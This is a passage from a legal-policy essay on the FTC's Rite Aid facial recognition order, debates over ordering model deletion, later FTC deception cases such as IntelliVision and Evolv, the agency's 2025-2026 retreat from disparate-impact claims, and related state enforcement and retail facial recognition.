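Suppose a company trains a model on ten million photographs and obtained ten thousand of them, or 0.1 percent, unlawfully. The Everalbum wording would require it to delete the whole model. Ordinary disgorgement would take only what the company gained from those ten thousand photographs, probably close to nothing. After deleting the model, the company could retrain on the remaining 9.99 million photographs and get nearly the same model, but it would have paid for training twice.

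Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that neither the law nor the logic of disgorgement would support deleting the largest language models. He gave the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI as an example in an early abstract. He proposes first asking how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If little of it does, the company's culpability, the balance of hardships, and the lack of a milder remedy, such as filtering the model's output or making it "unlearn" the data, might still justify deletion.

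Kaminski worries that the first question would bring back the valuation disputes that deletion is supposed to avoid. Privacy harms are hard to price, and a deletion order doesn't require a price. This worry is serious for a large model trained on data from many sources. It would have mattered little in Rite Aid's case, because every embedding on the watchlist came entirely from pictures the company had used in the challenged system. The proportionality objection is strong only for a vendor's general model, and it is doubtful that the clause covers such a model anyway.

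The best argument for a broad rule is deterrence. If a company caught training on unlawful data loses only the data, it has little reason not to try. Losing the model could cost far more than a fine, and the FTC often cannot impose a fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court also barred the agency from using one of its main powers to recover companies' past profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC can still order deletion after that ruling because these orders govern future conduct and don't take money. Kaminski suspects Chopra and Slaughter may have been building a replacement for the tools the agency was losing. That could help explain why the FTC used deletion more often after 2021, but not why it started doing so in 2019.

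There is little evidence so far of how well the threat of deletion works. Paravision had replaced its models, nobody has identified a Kurbo algorithm, and Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition almost four years before the order. None of the three seems to have lost a model that its business still depended on. A company whose main product is a single expensive model would have much more to fear, but it would also have a strong reason to fight the order in court. Courts have hardly considered the remedy, and Wilf-Townsend's objections would be among the company's first arguments.

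An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, accepts that deletion is a strong threat but objects that it wastes useful research. It suggests that the government publish the wrongfully obtained data instead, so that society gets some benefit from a harm already done. That would be a terrible idea in the cases here, because it would mean publishing children's weights and photographs of people whom a drugstore had accused of theft.

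### Orders after 2024

Kaminski's list of the FTC's deletion orders ends in 2024, with Rite Aid and the antivirus company Avast. Clear examples of the FTC or a state requiring model deletion in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In December 2025 it proposed a settlement with Illuminate Education, which held schoolchildren's personal information and had suffered a breach. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reported that Illuminate would have to delete data it did not need, but the firm's brief summary did not mention models. The FTC alleged that Illuminate had weak security, gave slow notice of the breach and kept data too long. Those allegations give the FTC less reason to order a model deleted than training on children's data would.

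## Whether later enforcement followed the order

The *Rite Aid* order has had little visible influence on later enforcement, whether judged by copied terms, citations to the case as guidance, or reliance on its legal theory that careless use of an error-prone system is unfair. Similar duties alone are weak evidence of influence, since risk assessments, testing and notice were standard advice for AI systems before 2023. Within a year of the order, the FTC was bringing its main AI cases as deception cases, and it later disowned some of the thinking behind the order.

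### Deception cases in 2024

The closest later case came in December 2024, against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for home security systems. The FTC charged the company only with deception. It alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claims of very high accuracy and "zero gender or racial bias", and that it had advertised training the software on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people.

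The settlement bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and requires competent and reliable testing to support any claim it makes about either. This duty is much lighter than Rite Aid's because IntelliVision can avoid the testing by dropping the claims. Rite Aid would have had to test a system before using it, whatever it told the public. The terms the FTC announced for IntelliVision include no risk assessment, complaint process or duty to shut down a bad system.

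The FTC mentioned Rite Aid in its press release more as case history than as guidance, describing it as the earlier of its two major facial recognition cases in a year. In advice to sellers published the same day, *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies*, Ensor (2024) referred readers to the biometric policy statement and a series of FTC articles about AI, but did not mention the Rite Aid order, which Bedoya had wanted companies to study.

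Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted for the IntelliVision settlement but wrote separately about the bias charge. The software had substantially different error rates by race and sex. Ferguson (2024), in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to say that unequal error rates are what "bias" means. Other definitions might depend on the developers' intentions or how hard they tried to avoid disparities. But a reasonable customer could take "zero bias" to mean equal error rates, and IntelliVision had not specified another meaning, so it needed proof that its error rates were equal. On this reasoning, IntelliVision's mistake was to deny the gap, whereas Rite Aid had made no claims about its system.

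The FTC's November 2024 case against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, shows a limit of deception law. According to the FTC, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. When school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. A false alarm can lead to a search of a student who has done nothing, which is close to what happened to Rite Aid's shoppers. But the FTC charged Evolv over its marketing, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. The case therefore protected schools that had relied on Evolv's claims when buying the scanners, but not the students being scanned. In *Rite Aid*, the FTC had used an unfairness theory to protect the shoppers whom the cameras recorded.

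### The FTC changes course

President Trump fired Bedoya and Slaughter in March 2025. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his power to fire them, and that the FTC now has only two members, both Republicans.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The complaint had included an unfairness charge, but the FTC concluded that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology because somebody might misuse it, and said the agency would target "fraud and tangible consumer harm".

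The FTC's decision to set aside the Rytr order was the first result of a White House plan that, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, directed the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions. That review covers Rite Aid's order. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* counted more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and warned that "little should be considered safe". There is no sign that the FTC has reopened Rite Aid's order, though, and its reasons in *Rytr* apply poorly there, because Rytr's tool might have helped someone deceive a shopper, while Rite Aid's employees, according to the FTC, had already searched a child.

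A regulation could extend the Rite Aid program to every retailer, but one is very unlikely for now. In January 2026, Mufarrige said of the FTC's planned rules that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related," according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026).

The FTC still brings cases about photographs of faces. In March 2026 it settled with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match, alleging that OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to an outside company despite promising not to share them that way. The terms the FTC listed only forbid the companies to misrepresent their privacy practices. They include nothing like Rite Aid's duty to tell everyone who had received its pictures to delete them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai, the facial recognition company that received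 the photos, certified to the FTC that it had deleted them anyway and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them.

In July 2026 the FTC went further and suggested that some efforts to reduce bias could break the law. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the agency warned that an AI company may deceive consumers if it steers a system's output away from what they expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI law. A clear disclosure might avoid the problem.

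In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) points out that this last concession undermines any claim that federal law overrides Colorado's. A company that can satisfy both laws by disclosing what it does faces no real conflict. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argued that obeying a state law cannot be deceptive, and that only Congress could override such laws. The ACLU (2026) added that turning down a tenant or a job applicant is conduct, which states may regulate, and that reasonable consumers expect AI systems to follow the law.

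The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. For facial recognition, that premise is usually wrong. A face match is either right or wrong, so a system that stops mistaking Black women for other people becomes more accurate. Equality and accuracy conflict only if a company closes the gap in error rates by making more mistakes about everyone else, which the Rite Aid order did not require.

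### The August 2026 policy statement

On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law. It also gave up every discrimination claim under Section 5, including claims of intentional discrimination. It will still pursue lenders for intentional discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The FTC's legal argument is that when Congress bans discrimination, it uses that word and specifies the setting (such as housing or jobs), the protected groups and the defenses. Section 5 does neither. Chopra had described it as a "gap-filler" for the civil rights laws, but Congress passed the relevant language in 1938, decades before most of those laws. The FTC adds that courts expect clear wording before they let an agency claim such a broad power. A federal court in Texas applied that principle in 2023, when it rejected a nearly identical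 theory from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose unfairness power Congress had modeled on the FTC's.

The FTC also accuses its former majority of keeping the theory from being tested in court. In August 2024 the majority charged Coulter, a car dealer that had agreed to settle, with unfair discrimination. The next day it sued Asbury, a dealer that had decided to fight, on substantively identical facts but left out that charge.

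The FTC's policy argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes companies toward the racial decisions that civil rights law is supposed to prevent. Nearly every business practice affects some groups more than others, so the only reliable way for a company to avoid a lawsuit is to adjust its decisions until outcomes are equal across groups. Companies can try to justify a disparity as a business necessity, but the FTC thinks this defense protects them poorly in practice. It also objects to the statistics. When customers' race isn't recorded, investigators often estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method with high error rates for minorities.

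Critics answer that discrimination can be unintentional, which is the best argument for applying disparate-impact law to AI. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* gives the example of a health-care algorithm that allocated less money to Black patients because of patterns in its data. The FTC says that courts are experienced at exposing neutral excuses for deliberate discrimination, but an algorithm like this may discriminate without anyone intending it to, so courts would find no hidden motive.

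The argument is weaker for Section 5, because the need for a power does not show that Congress granted it. Free Press defends the FTC's authority under the credit law and hardly addresses Section 5. The FTC has the stronger position on Section 5, since one court has agreed with it and none has disagreed. The credit law is a closer question, because the FTC concedes that some district courts have allowed disparate-impact claims under it, though no appeals court has.

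The FTC's statement does not mention Rite Aid or facial recognition. Along with the statement, the FTC announced agreements to change some compliance obligations for the car dealers Napleton and Passport and for a person formerly associated with Coulter, but not for Rite Aid. One of the FTC's objections was that the old majority in *Passport* and *Coulter* had treated the price gap between groups as the unfair practice itself, without identifying the conduct behind it. This objection helps distinguish *Rite Aid*, where the FTC had described the conduct at length.

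### What the FTC could still do

The main charge in *Rite Aid*, Count I, does not depend on a theory of discrimination, because a false accusation of theft injures a shopper of any race. The FTC could therefore bring the same charge again without contradicting its new policy.

The FTC already pursues similar mistakes under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The ACLU cites a July 2026 settlement with RentGrow under that act over inaccurate tenant screening. Years before it sued Rite Aid, the FTC also brought a case against RealPage over software that produced false positives, wrongly tying some prospective tenants to criminal records. Both cases resemble *Rite Aid*, but neither resulted from it.

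Testing by race is harder to reconcile with the new policy. The FTC called race-based analysis of outcomes "pernicious" when it announced the August statement, but the Rite Aid order requires the company to compare error rates by race. A defender of the order could argue that counting wrong matches is different from comparing outcomes because it measures whether the system works. The order also avoids the guesswork that the FTC dislikes, since test subjects must consent and can state their own race. These are good arguments, but the present commissioners seem very unlikely to write such a requirement into a new order.

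Later orders could keep the rest of the program and require only an overall error rate, but that would miss differences between groups. Suppose one group makes up 10 percent of 100,000 scans and has a false alert rate of 1 percent, while everyone else has a rate of 0.1 percent. The first group gets 100 false alerts and everyone else gets 90. The overall rate is 0.19 percent, which may look tolerable even though the first group gets more than half of the false alerts with only a tenth of the scans.

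The biometric policy statement, which tells companies to judge their safeguards from the standpoint of the group most at risk, apparently remains in effect. In January 2026 the FTC's web page for Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya's *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* described all three as former commissioners but carried no notice of withdrawal, and there is no sign of one since.

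The FTC could still withdraw its biometric policy statement. In September 2026, it withdrew a 2021 statement about health apps, according to MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026). The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gave several reasons and called each one sufficient by itself. One was that a later regulation had replaced the statement, which is not true of the biometric statement. But others were the president's deregulatory agenda and a general wish to avoid unnecessary guidance, which the FTC could cite to withdraw almost any policy statement.

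### The states

In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded to the federal retreat on civil rights with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance defends disparate-impact liability as a long-standing and constitutional tool, and notes that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. It also recommends data collection and training, which somewhat resembles the Rite Aid program. But the attorneys general are defending claims about unequal effects under civil rights laws, while the FTC charged Rite Aid with carelessness under a consumer law.

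Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to the order's terms. It required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to assess the risk of discrimination and notify the people affected. These duties were probably modeled on the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, because the law pointed companies to it. The Rite Aid case may also have had some influence, since the legislature passed the law five months after the FTC sued. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law. Moriarty writes that the new version uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as the standard for bias in housing, jobs, lending and other critical decisions.

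The Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, in July 2025. She alleged that its automated underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using the loan default rate of the college they had attended. Bedoya had used a very similar lender as an example when he argued for extending the Rite Aid program to credit. Earnest must now test its models for unfair results and keep written rules for using them. These requirements closely resemble his proposal, but lenders had run fair-lending tests for years before *Rite Aid*, and the attorney general relied on disparate impact, which the FTC had not charged.

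The largest biometric settlements have even less in common with *Rite Aid*. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition in users' photos, and Google agreed in 2025 to pay the state nearly as much over biometric data and other privacy claims. Texas law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a faceprint or voiceprint for a commercial purpose, so a company can break the law even if its software never makes a mistake. A retailer may worry more about the Texas cases than about *Rite Aid* because of the sums, but they give it no reason to test for false matches.

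Private lawsuits may do more for the job applicants Bedoya had in mind. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued the maker of applicant-screening software after employers using it turned him down for more than a hundred jobs. A federal court in California let his disparate-impact claims go forward in 2024. He did not need to show that applicants are consumers, which would have been difficult under Section 5.

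### Rite Aid closes while other stores scan

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy in October 2023 and again in May 2025, and closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years left on its facial recognition ban. The conditions for using the technology again therefore never took effect, and nobody has learned whether a drugstore chain could run the program they required, what it would cost, or how many false accusations it would prevent.

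Other retailers now use facial recognition. In January 2026, Wegmans had signs at its New York City supermarkets notifying shoppers that it was collecting biometric data. The company said it used facial recognition in a small fraction of its stores to identify people it had previously flagged for misconduct. Rite Aid had used it in much the same way, but without notifying shoppers at the door. The Wegmans signs are required by a 2021 city law that predates the Rite Aid order.

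Shoppers elsewhere may have no such protection. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) describes a building in downtown Spokane that scans the face of everyone who walks in, and calls the technology "virtually unregulated" in Washington state. The state has had a biometric privacy law since 2017, but it exempts systems meant to prevent shoplifting.
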